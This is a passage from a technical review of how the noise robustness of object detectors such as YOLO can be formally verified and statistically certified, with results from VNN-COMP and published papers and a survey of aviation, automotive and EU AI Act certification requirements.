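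Splitting can double the number of cases for every neuron whose input may be positive or negative, so twenty such neurons can give about a million cases. Liu and colleagues point out that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm stays fast on every network as networks grow.

Interval bounds also get looser with depth. Suppose one layer turns two values a and b into a + b and a − b, and the next layer recovers a and b by taking half the sum and half the difference. If a and b can each vary by ±w, IBP gives ±2w after the first layer and still ±2w after the second, although the true range is ±w again. After ten such pairs of layers, the computed range is 1,024 times as wide as the true one. Layers in real networks do not reverse each other this exactly, but their neurons share inputs in every layer, so the same kind of error builds up.

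### The lowest possible IoU

A proof for a detector must also cover the box's position. The verifier gives a range for each of the four edges, and the engineer needs the lowest IoU with the true box that these ranges allow. IoU is a ratio of two areas, which are calculated by multiplying lengths that depend on the edges' positions. The standard tools handle weighted sums well, but IoU is neither linear nor piecewise linear.

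*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of bounding the IoU. The group, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wanted to verify a detector that finds the runway during a landing. The simpler method, Vanilla IoU, applies interval arithmetic to every step of the IoU formula. The better one, Optimal IoU, uses the fact that the IoU rises whenever an edge of the predicted box moves closer to the matching edge of the true box, wherever the other three edges are. The lowest IoU must therefore occur with every edge at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check.

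The difference can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and each edge of the predicted box can be up to 4 pixels off. The smallest possible overlap is 32 × 92 = 2,944 pixels, and the largest possible predicted box covers 48 × 108 = 5,184. Vanilla IoU combines the two and gives 2,944 / (4,000 + 5,184 − 2,944) = 0.47, below the usual limit of 0.5. But no single box can have both the smallest overlap and the largest area. The worst of the 16 boxes is the smallest one, with an IoU of 2,944 / 4,000 = 0.74.

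Even Optimal IoU is exact only for the ranges of box edges it is given. If those ranges are too wide, or if the edges actually move together, the true worst-case IoU is higher than the computed one.

Cohen and colleagues tried both versions on two small networks. One locates a handwritten digit on a black 90 × 90 pixel image, and the other locates a runway in a simulated 256 × 256 pixel view. The table gives the share of boxes for which they could prove an IoU of at least 0.5. CROWN-IBP is a mixture of CROWN and IBP that needs less computation.

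| Bounds on the network | Bounds on the IoU | Digits, ε = 0.0002 | Digits, ε = 0.0004 | Runways, ε = 0.0004 | Runways, ε = 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | Vanilla | 76.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN | Vanilla | 97.4% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | Optimal | 100% | 35.9% | 8.3% | 0% |
| CROWN | Optimal | 100% | 66.6% | 97.2% | 27.8% |

Plain IBP did not prove any box robust, even though the networks have only four to six layers with weights. Optimal IoU made a large difference and added almost no computing time.

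These bounds are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do inside a network, an ε of 0.0008 is a fifth of a grey level. An ordinary image file cannot store such a small change, so the original is the only stored image of the network's input size within the bound. The proof still covers tiny differences that arise later, for example when software resizes the picture. Brightness changes are easier to cover because they add the same amount to every pixel, which leaves only one unknown number. The group's proofs covered 94.4% of the runway boxes for a shift of up to about one grey level and 66.7% for two.

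The runway images are also an easy test set, with 40 simulated views of one airport in clear weather. Both networks always return exactly one box, without a confidence score. The proofs therefore rule out a badly displaced box, but they do not cover the more common way of losing an object, in which its score falls below the detector's confidence threshold.

In a simulated approach, a small brightness change weakened the bounds most when the aircraft was far from the runway, where the guaranteed IoU fell as low as 0.34. Cohen and colleagues call the network unstable at that distance. They may be right, since the same error in pixels lowers IoU more for the smaller box around a distant runway, but a low bound shows only that the proof could not guarantee a higher IoU.

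### Putting the IoU test inside the network

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, avoided the division by rewriting the condition. An IoU above the limit τ means that

overlap − τ · union > 0

For an overlap of 3,000 pixels, a union of 5,000 and τ = 0.5, the left side is 3,000 − 0.5 × 5,000 = 500, so the box is good enough. The group added this calculation as extra layers at the end of the network. A general verifier can then treat the result like any other score, although computing the areas still requires multiplying two uncertain lengths.

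They used α,β-CROWN, which first attacks the image, then computes quick bounds and finally splits the problem into cases. It can therefore find real failures as well as prove their absence, while the method of Cohen and colleagues can only prove their absence or return no result. The networks followed Cohen and colleagues' design, with two to three convolutional layers and two to three other layers, and located digits, runways or traffic signs. An extra output classified the digit or sign.

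On digits, Elboher and colleagues' method proved 183 of 680 cases safe and found failures in 240. The best version of the Airbus method that they tested proved 240 safe and left the rest undecided. On runways, the new method found 259 failures but again proved fewer cases safe, 135 against 263. (Its runway results add up to 680 cases instead of 720, and the text gives a total for solved cases that is 40 higher, so either the 259 or the 135 is probably too low.) The paper says its method solves about 70% more cases, which is true only because it counts failures as solved. The comparison also left out the strongest version of the Airbus method, Optimal IoU with full CROWN.

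Some of those failures may have little to do with noise. The runway network's average IoU on ordinary test images was 0.52, barely above the limit of 0.5, so many of its boxes probably fell below the limit even without noise. The number of failures also depends heavily on the limit, τ. With an ε of 0.01, or 2.5 grey levels, the verifier found failures for 4 of 100 traffic signs at τ = 0.5, 28 at τ = 0.6 and 58 at τ = 0.7. An engineer who reports a share of proved cases should therefore also report τ and the accuracy on unchanged images.

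### A small YOLO in the verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark with a much reduced YOLOv2. Its designers replaced the backbone with a far smaller network and trained the model on attacked images. The model's input is an image of 52 by 52 pixels with three color channels, or 8,112 values, about 150 times fewer than a normal YOLO model takes. A pedestrian who measures 40 by 100 pixels in a 640-pixel image would cover about 3 by 8 pixels here. The model outputs 845 boxes, five for each cell in a 13 by 13 grid.

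A verifier has to prove that, for every allowed change, at least one box still predicts the object with a confidence above a threshold. The 72 cases had an average time limit of five minutes.

| Tool | Cases proved, out of 72 | Time per proved case |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 66 | usually about 2.2 s, up to 6.6 s |
| NeuralSAT | 64 | usually about 2.8 s, up to 77 s |
| Vibecheck | 64 | 21 to 148 s |
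| PyRAT | 50 | usually about 2 s, up to 282 s |
| SuperSimple | 8 | 116 to 137 s |

No tool found a failure, and six cases remained open. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, ran without a graphics processor, so its times are not comparable with the others. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The α,β-CROWN team designed the YOLO benchmark, which may have helped its tool a little, but the tool also came first in the competition as a whole. It also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

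Proofs for this kind of network are thus quick and mostly successful, but they cover only its raw output. Non-maximum suppression (NMS), which runs afterward, can still delete the good box. Cohen, Elboher and their colleagues also left out NMS.

### From 52 pixels to 640

Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation on a full YOLO model, with a 640-pixel colour input, may need more than 5,000 GB of memory. The graphics processors in the competition had 24 GB. The estimate fits linear bounds like those of CROWN. For a YOLO model with 705,600 outputs, storing one weight for each pair of output and input values takes 705,600 × 1,228,800 × 4 bytes, or about 3,500 GB, and storing both upper and lower bounds takes twice that. The estimate cannot refer to plain intervals, because they need little more memory than running the network twice.

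The software could calculate these weights in batches, or only for the boxes near one pedestrian, so memory alone wouldn't necessarily prevent the calculation. But batches take more time, and a larger network has more neurons to split on. Plain IBP, which needs less computation, already failed on networks with a handful of layers.

A network's size alone does not rule out a proof. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those cases changed only a single pixel. Another benchmark had 1.2 million input values, about as many as a full YOLO model takes. Four tools found failures in all six of its cases, which left nothing to prove, so the result shows only that searching for failures works at this size.

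Networks trained to be easy to verify allow proofs for larger bounds, but they are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right on 83.5% of unchanged images and provably right on 66.0% for changes of up to 2 grey levels. A version trained for 8 grey levels is right on only 57.2% of unchanged images and provably right on 35.5%. A detector that lost this much accuracy would miss many pedestrians even in unchanged images.

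### Changes outside the bound

A proof at ε = 1/255 would not cover most camera noise. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 grey levels, about half of all noisy copies of a 640-pixel image stay within one grey level at every value after rounding. At σ = 1, almost none do. The daylight camera in the earlier example had noise of 1.8 grey levels in mid-grey areas, so its pictures would fall outside the bound. Raising ε until it contains them makes the proof much harder, because the bound then also includes every optimised pattern of that strength. Studies of human vision can help to choose ε, but they don't make this proof easier. One-pixel shifts, haze and compression need separate proofs, each with its own definition of what may change.

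When a system uses several networks, its guarantee extends only to the smallest bound proved for any of them. Cohen and colleagues considered a landing system in which a second network locates the corners of the runway inside the detector's box. The detector's proofs held for all the tested runway images up to an ε of 0.0002, but earlier proofs for a corner network covered every case only up to 0.00000001.

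### From the network to the running program

Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation, so its result can depend on their order. A score very close to the threshold may therefore pass in the proof but fail in the car. If a counterexample breaks the required condition only when the competition's organisers allow an error of 0.0001, they accept it but do not count it as evidence against another tool's proof. PyRAT can take rounding into account, but only when it runs on an ordinary processor. A chip that stores the network's numbers with 8 bits changes them far more than this rounding does, so the engineer would have to verify the 8-bit version of the network.

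Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN, which came from a benchmark whose designers had hidden failures on purpose. On other benchmarks, the organisers catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases in about a second each, while the next best tool reported 123. It is unclear from the scores whether this is a real advance or an error, because the designers had removed most cases with known failures. A false proof on the YOLO benchmark would also have gone unnoticed, though several tools agreed on most cases, which is some reassurance. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

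### One proof, one image

Each of these proofs covers only one photograph and the versions of it within the bound. A camera that takes 15 images a second produces 54,000 an hour. At 2.2 seconds each, α,β-CROWN would need 33 hours to verify them, even for the reduced YOLOv2, so an engineer can only verify a sample. If the designers had picked the 72 competition images at random from the scenes in which a car will drive, 66 proofs would suggest that between 83% and 96% of new images are provable too. That estimate would not guarantee anything about a particular unverified image.

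## Statistical guarantees for real detectors

A full-size YOLO model is too large for today's proofs, but an engineer can still run it on many noisy images and draw a statistical conclusion. This is weaker than a proof, because it limits how often noise hides an object without ruling it out, and because the sample may have been misleading. Liu and colleagues state the goal as follows for one object in one image:

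with confidence of at least 1 − β, P(the detector returns a correct box) ≥ 1 − α

P is the probability over noise drawn from a stated distribution, such as uniform noise between −ε and +ε. The allowed miss rate is α, and β is the risk of certifying an object whose miss rate exceeds α. The method does not change the network or use its internals, and it analyzes only the NMS step mathematically.

### From samples to a range of outputs

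The software runs the network on 30,000 noisy copies of the image. For every number in the raw output, it records the largest deviation from the value for the clean image. It then runs the network on 5,000 new noisy copies and finds the largest ratio c of a new deviation to the recorded deviation for the same number. Multiplying each recorded deviation by c gives a range for each number.

Suppose a pedestrian's box has a score of 0.40 in the clean image, the first batch moved this score by at most 0.045, and c is 1.2. The range is then 0.40 ± 0.054 (1.2 × 0.045), which stays above the confidence threshold of 0.25. With a clean score of 0.30, the range would start at 0.246, so the software could not rule out a miss even if the lowest sampled score was 0.255.

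The second batch has to settle only one number, c, and this keeps the sample small. The group uses a formula from control engineering:

n ≥ 2 ln(1/β) / α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α) / α

For α = β = 0.0099, the three terms are 932.4, 2 and 1,072.4, which add up to just under 2,007, so 2,007 samples are enough. The group used 5,000. This gives 99% confidence that at least 99% of noisy copies produce outputs entirely within the ranges. The guarantee does not depend on the first batch, which only keeps the ranges narrow. Under the same theory, setting a separate limit for each of a YOLO model's 25,200 boxes would take about 11.6 million samples.

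### NMS and false alarms

Next, an optimisation program searches the ranges for any output that would lose the object. The object is safe if one well-fitting box passes the threshold with the right class throughout the ranges, and no badly fitting box can cause NMS to delete it. This search adds no statistical uncertainty. It takes 4.9 seconds per object on average, because the software first discards most of the candidate boxes.

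However, like the interval bounds in formal proofs, the ranges include combinations the network never produces, such as the good box's lowest score together with a competing box's highest.

When the search finds an output without the object, the software therefore tests whether the network could produce anything like it. It runs the network on another 2,000 noisy copies of the image and measures how far each output lies from the one the search found. The smallest distance alone would be misleading because each output contains so many numbers that any two outputs tend to lie far apart. Even a real output would seem impossible for the network to produce.

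To correct for this, the software measures distances between outputs that the network did produce. It takes 3,000 of them, finds the nearest distance B and the farthest distance A to ten others, and keeps the largest value of B / (A − B), called C. It can then remove from the ranges everything within this radius of the suspicious output:

radius = (nearest − C · (farthest − nearest)) / (1 + 2C), or 0 if this is negative

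If C is 2 and the suspicious output's distances from the samples range from 40 to 45, the radius is (40 − 10) / 5 = 6. If the distances range from 10 to 15, as they might for a real output, the radius is 0 and the alarm remains.

One round of this raised the guaranteed IoU by an average of 0.08 to 0.10 at ε = 1/255 and 0.11 to 0.17 at 2/255. The group stops after one round because each round adds another α to the allowed miss rate and slightly more than another β to the risk of error. After that round, using 37,000 samples per object, the group claims with 98% confidence that the detector finds the object in at least 98% of noisy copies. The software labels every object without this guarantee "unsafe", although some are only unproven.

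### Eight YOLO models

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, from YOLOv3 to YOLO11, on 527 objects in 100 COCO images with uniform noise. To check the certificates, they ran each model on a million more noisy copies and counted an object as robust only if the model found it every time, with an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Model | Objects missed at least once, ε = 1/255 | Objects missed at least once, ε = 2/255 | Certified objects never missed, ε = 1/255 | Certified objects never missed, ε = 2/255 |
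|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 153 | 162 | 99.4% | 100% |
| YOLOv3-SPP | 163 | 171 | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv5m | 173 | 183 | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| YOLOv5x | 140 | 155 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| YOLOv8m | 151 | 166 | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| YOLOv8x | 142 | 157 | 100% | 99.7% |
| YOLO11m | 164 | 181 | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| YOLO11x | 137 | 148 | 98.9% | 99.4% |

The last two columns give the share of certified objects that the model detected in all million copies, not the detectors' accuracy. This test is much stricter than the certificate requires, since an object that the model misses in 1% of copies would still qualify for a certificate for 98%.

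Based on the published rates, the method certified about 65% to 71% of all objects at ε = 1/255 and 59% to 65% at 2/255. At 2/255, it failed to certify 6% to 15% of the robust objects because the ranges were too wide.

The group did not go beyond 2/255 in these tests. According to the paper, larger bounds make the networks so fragile that very few samples are enough to find a failure, so methods cannot be compared, but it gives no figures for this. This is hard to reconcile with Görnhardt and colleagues' finding that random noise of up to 4 grey levels left Faster R-CNN's average precision unchanged on road scenes, unless many objects were lost without changing the average.

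Uniform noise at ε = 2/255 has a standard deviation of 1.15 grey levels, less than the 1.8 in the earlier example of a camera in daylight, so the certificates do not cover ordinary camera noise. The group also tested 40 images from its own autonomous vehicles, and every certified object survived. But the noise bounds were one third and two thirds of a grey level, and rounding to whole grey levels would remove the weaker noise completely.

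### How many objects the noise hid

Between 26% and 35% of the objects were missed at least once. This includes objects that the model had already missed in the clean image, which the paper does not separate from those missed because of noise. Miller and colleagues' two detectors missed a similar share of COCO objects without added noise, so objects missed in the clean images probably make up most of the total.

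The increase in missed objects between the two bounds is more informative. YOLO11m missed 164 objects at least once at ε = 1/255 and 181 at 2/255. At least 17 objects were therefore detected in all one million copies with the weaker noise but missed at least once with the stronger noise. For the other models, the increase was between 8 and 15. These increases are 2% to 5% of the objects that had been robust. The stronger noise has a PSNR of 47 dB, which makes it far weaker than the noise in the YOLOv4 street photograph.

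These figures come closest to counting the individual objects that current YOLO models miss because of imperceptible random noise. They do not measure how often each object is missed, since an object missed once in a million copies counts the same as one missed in half of them.

The group reports even less for Gaussian noise. It tested YOLO11x on 50 images with σ of one third and two thirds of a grey level, but reports only that 98% to 100% of the certified objects were robust. It also used Gaussian noise on ten images to test for false appearances.

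### What a 2% miss rate means

Suppose a camera takes 30 images a second of an unchanging scene, with fresh noise in each image. A detector that misses an object in 2% of the images then misses it once every 1.7 seconds on average. The tracker in the earlier example would lose the object about every four months if the misses are independent, but every 20 seconds if they are persistent (q = 0.8).

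The 2% is an upper limit, and the million-copy test suggests that most certified objects are far below it. But each certificate, like a formal proof, covers only one image. Producing one took 43 to 147 seconds on average on a server with eight graphics processors, and someone has to draw the pedestrian's true box. The method suits a laboratory, where an engineer can apply it to selected recorded scenes.

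### Counting trials without a failure

There is a simpler way to reach the same kind of statement. An engineer runs the complete detector, including NMS, on n noisy copies of an image and checks each time whether the pedestrian is still in the output. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no miss at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be at most 0.05:

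(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p for small p

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed without a miss | Average time between misses at that rate, 30 images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 1.7 seconds |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 33 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 9 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 year |

For a single image, a computer that processes 300 images a second would finish 3,000 trials in ten seconds, but three billion would take 116 days. The engineer must also fix the number of trials in advance and accept the outcome. An object with a miss rate of 2% passes the 150-trial test about one time in twenty, so anyone who keeps repeating a failed test with new noise will eventually get a pass.

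By this rule, Liu and colleagues' 37,000 samples look less impressive, because 194 trials without a miss are enough to meet their target of a miss rate of at most 2% with 98% confidence. At the same confidence, 37,000 trials without a miss would support a rate below about 0.011%, which is some 190 times stricter. The paper compares its method with the 11.6 million samples needed to set a limit for each of 25,200 boxes, but counting whether a pedestrian was found doesn't require those limits.

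The longer method adds a margin. A plain count treats scores of 0.26 and 0.90 alike as long as the box passes, while Liu and colleagues refuse a certificate when the score's range reaches the threshold. The margin could help if the camera's noise is slightly stronger than the test noise, though the guarantee doesn't cover that case. For a statement about the miss rate alone, the plain count takes less work and is easier to check.

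### Median smoothing

Neither kind of sampling protects against an attacker, who does not draw noise at random. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that also covers optimised changes, but it requires modifying the detector. Its method, median smoothing, makes 2,000 copies of each image with strong Gaussian noise added, runs the detector on every copy, and reports the median of each box coordinate.

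A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of the change. If that length is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the results cannot differ much. With Φ as the normal distribution function used earlier, any change of length below r keeps the median between two percentiles of the results for the unchanged image:

lower percentile = Φ(−r/σ), upper percentile = Φ(r/σ)

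The group used σ = 0.25 and r = 0.36 on the 0 to 1 scale, which gives Φ(−1.44) = 7.5% and Φ(1.44) = 92.5%. If the left edge of a pedestrian's box is at column 96 at the lower percentile and column 103 at the upper one, no change shorter than 0.36 can move the median edge outside that interval. The software bounds all four edges this way and then calculates the lowest IoU with the true box that those bounds allow. The class label must be the same at both percentiles.

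An average would give a much weaker guarantee, because a few extreme results can shift it far. For an average edge at column 320 of a 640-pixel-wide image, the corresponding bounds are columns 48 and 592, which are too far apart to be useful.

The detector also returns lists of boxes that vary in length and order, so the software has to match boxes across the copies. It groups them by class and by position in the image, sorts each group by location, and treats a missing box as one with infinite coordinates. A pedestrian missing from more than 7.5% of the copies therefore has an infinite upper bound and gets no certificate. One lost box can also shift the others in its group by one place in the order and worsen their bounds.

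This requirement is hard to meet, since σ = 0.25 is 64 grey levels, enough noise to obscure the picture. Chiang and colleagues put a denoising network in front of the detector to make detection workable at this noise level. The table gives the average precision at an IoU of 0.5 on 5,000 COCO images.

| Detector | Original | Smoothed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 32.0% | 4.2% |
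| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Smoothing reduced YOLOv3's average precision by a third before any attack, and only a tiny part of the remaining precision was guaranteed. Without the denoiser, the smoothed precision was 9.5% and the certified precision was 0.4%.

The true robustness of the smoothed detector may be much better than 4.2%. When the group attacked it within the permitted length, recall fell by only 1.1%, which they take as a sign that the bound is loose. However, their attack estimated its direction from only five noisy copies at a time, and a more thorough attack might have reduced recall further.

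### How short a length of 0.36 is

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives the usual conversion between limiting the overall length of a change and limiting the change to each value. To cover every change of up to ε in each of d values, the guaranteed length must be at least ε√d. A guaranteed length of 0.36 covers about 1.7 grey levels per value in a small CIFAR-10 picture, but only 0.08 in a 640×640 colour image. Covering one full grey level in the larger image would take twelve times the length.

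A change can also concentrate on a few pixels. A change of length 0.36 can alter 8,427 values by one grey level each. A pedestrian of 40 by 100 pixels has 12,000 colour values, so a one-level change confined to that pedestrian can exceed the guarantee.

Stronger noise would extend the guaranteed length but make the pictures still harder to read, and weaker noise would do the reverse. Liu and colleagues calculate that with σ of a third of a grey level, guaranteeing a length of just two grey levels would take about 3.9 billion samples. That length is six standard deviations, so there would have to be enough samples to rule out failures as rare as one in a billion.

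### Later work on smoothing

Much of the later progress has been with image classifiers. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) removes the noise by putting a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, in front of a classifier. It needs only one pass per noisy copy instead of hundreds. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that these models estimate the noise inaccurately, and trained the classifier to handle the resulting errors. This raised the share of pictures with a guarantee in each of its three datasets. Since a much simpler denoiser raised YOLOv3's certified precision tenfold, better ones would probably help detectors too.

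*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) computes certificates for classifiers nearly ten times as fast by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each image. With the same speedup, a detector would still need the equivalent of about 200 runs per image.

Other groups have applied the median itself to new tasks. *COMMIT* (2024) uses it on the three-dimensional boxes predicted by driving systems that combine several sensors, and derives a lower bound on the boxes' IoU for a chosen family of transformations. *FS-IQA* (2025) uses it in programs that rate picture quality, and adds the noise to the network's internal features instead of the pixels.

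Speed remains the main obstacle to using median smoothing on the road. At 2,000 runs per image, a detector processing 30 images a second would have to run 60,000 times a second. In a July 2026 review of the field, Lébé and colleagues consider median smoothing hard to use wherever a detector has to respond quickly. They describe certified defences for detectors as being at an early stage.

### Random noise or any small change

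Liu and colleagues compared their certificates with those from median smoothing under weak Gaussian noise, and found their own equally reliable in two of four settings and slightly more reliable in the other two. The comparison is little help in choosing between the two methods, because they guarantee different things.

| | Liu and colleagues | Median smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Detector covered | The original | A modified one that takes medians over many runs |
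| Changes covered | Random noise from one stated distribution | Every change up to a stated length |
| Misses allowed | Up to 2% of noisy copies | None within that length |
| Remaining doubt | 2% risk of a wrong certificate | 0.001% risk for each bound on a coordinate |

A manufacturer that installs ordinary YOLOv3 cannot cite a certificate for smoothed YOLOv3, since the two are different programs with different outputs. A certificate for random noise also does not cover attacks, even those within the same ε. Liu and colleagues ran such attacks, and the IoU they reached differed from the certified lower limit by 0.42 to 0.53 on average. They treat a smaller gap as a sign of a more precise bound, which is doubtful for random noise because a correct guarantee about typical noise may lie far above the worst case.

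For sensor noise, the guarantee about the original detector applies, provided that the noise model resembles the camera's noise. Where outsiders can edit the image files, only the second kind of guarantee addresses the threat, and so far it covers only changes so small that it has little practical use.

### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate can also guarantee the stability of a wrong prediction. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that certificates for classifiers measure the distance to the nearest image with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. A classifier that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for each one. If an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate may measure only the distance back to the correct label.

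In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) altered photographs in ways people do not notice. The changes caused smoothed classifiers to give the wrong label with a strong certificate, sometimes stronger than the one for the original photograph.

The guarantee still holds mathematically. If the original photograph had a valid certificate, the attack must have changed it by more than the certified length. A change can therefore exceed that length and still be too faint to see. Vo and colleagues advise caution in treating a certificate as evidence that the label is correct.

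They tested classifiers, but the same confusion can arise with detectors. In the laboratory, Liu and colleagues and Chiang and colleagues both compare each box with the object's true position, so a stable but wrong box doesn't count as correct. A car on the road has no true positions to compare with. If it computed certificates while driving, they could show at most that its list of boxes would stay the same under small changes to the input, and a list that omits a pedestrian can also be stable.

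## What certification asks for and what this evidence can support

To get a vehicle with a detector approved, an engineer has to fit proofs, certificates and test results into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several standards and laws set out what a safety case must cover, and most mention robustness. None of those in force specifies how much noise a detector must tolerate or how often noise may make it lose an object.

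### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, such as failing to detect a pedestrian because of ordinary camera noise. Engineers who follow it list the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the vehicle under them, and then search for dangerous conditions they missed. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the developer sets the limit and has to defend it. As Borg, Henriksson and colleagues point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), each company also decides how to collect its evidence and why that evidence is enough. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so optimised perturbations are relevant under it only as a way to find weak spots.

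ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to components that use AI. It covers safety requirements, training data and the argument that connects them, but it sets no pass/fail threshold for noise. Philip Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a US standard that requires a safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle. Much of the standard lists topics the case must address, and the developer sets the performance limits.

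The ISO/IEC 24029 series applies to neural networks in any product. Its first part (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness, and its second (2023) covers formal methods, including the kind of proof Cohen and colleagues attempted for runways. ISO has started work on another part, about statistical methods. The series can help an engineer state a robustness property precisely, but someone still has to choose ε.

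All of these documents are voluntary, although a contract or a regulation can make them binding.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing among the evidence it expects for a system that uses AI. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the validation covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. The paper gives no limits for noise or missed objects. EASA instead says the amount of evidence should match the risk and how heavily people rely on the system.

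EASA's more detailed texts are not yet binding either. In November 2025 it proposed a set of specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, and in June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its guidance on machine learning. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would add the general specifications to the rules for each area of aviation.

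Industry is writing its own standard in parallel, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is still a draft. EUROCAE's first target was the end of 2025. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now gives 31 December 2026. The supporting material and worked use cases are due in mid-2027. A manufacturer certifying a runway detector today therefore has no finished industry standard to follow.

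### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but does not define that level. (The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the article in full.) Providers must declare their accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use, but the paragraph that sets this requirement does not prevent them from declaring only mAP.

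Sensor noise and adversarial noise come under different paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within the system or its environment, which fits camera noise, and it allows providers to achieve robustness through backup systems. Paragraph 5 covers attacks, including adversarial examples. It requires measures against them only "where appropriate", so one could argue that few attackers can alter the pixels a car's detector receives. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

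The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates in July 2026. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Once the EU has published those standards, a provider who follows them will have a presumption of conformity, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The standards could therefore supply the numbers that Article 15 lacks.

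Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Section B of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the laws on vehicles, aviation and several other kinds of transport. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk systems in products covered by those laws, and Article 15 is not one of them. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under the transport laws, so Article 15's requirements will apply to a pedestrian detector in a car only in the form those rules give them.

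The 2026 regulation moved machinery to the same list, which affects detectors in factory robots. The duty is stronger for machinery, because the Commission must add health and safety requirements that reflect Article 15 and apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay under the direct rules, so a program that finds malaria parasites in blood images could face Article 15 itself, unlike a car's emergency brake.

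| Document | Status in December 2026 | Binding? | Limit for noise or lost objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | No | No, the developer sets one |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | No | No |
| UL 4600 | First published 2020 | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Parts 1 and 2 published | No | No |
| EASA's specifications and guidance | Proposals | Not yet | None in EASA's 2026 summary |
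| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | No | Not final |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, but only indirectly for cars and aircraft | No |

The lack of numeric limits is partly deliberate. A miss rate that is harmless in a parking aid could be fatal in an emergency braking system, so a single limit for all detectors would make little sense. The developer therefore has to derive the limit, and a regulator has to judge the derivation.

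### SMIRK, a complete safety case for a YOLOv5 detector

Borg and colleagues published such a derivation in full for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They followed the draft ISO 21448 standard and AMLAS, a University of York method that requires 34 items of evidence for a machine-learning component.

When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, the software gives the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 model. If the model detects a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training pictures, and a few rules check that the object behaves plausibly. The car brakes only if the object passes every step. The group set YOLOv5's confidence threshold to 0.448, well above the usual 0.25, to keep false detections rare.

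SMIRK's operating conditions are deliberately easy. It works on straight rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with a clean sensor and at most one pedestrian in view. Four robustness requirements apply within 50 metres. The detector has to work in every situation the operating conditions allow, and it has to recognise upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size and appearance. Image noise, blur and compression do not appear in these requirements.

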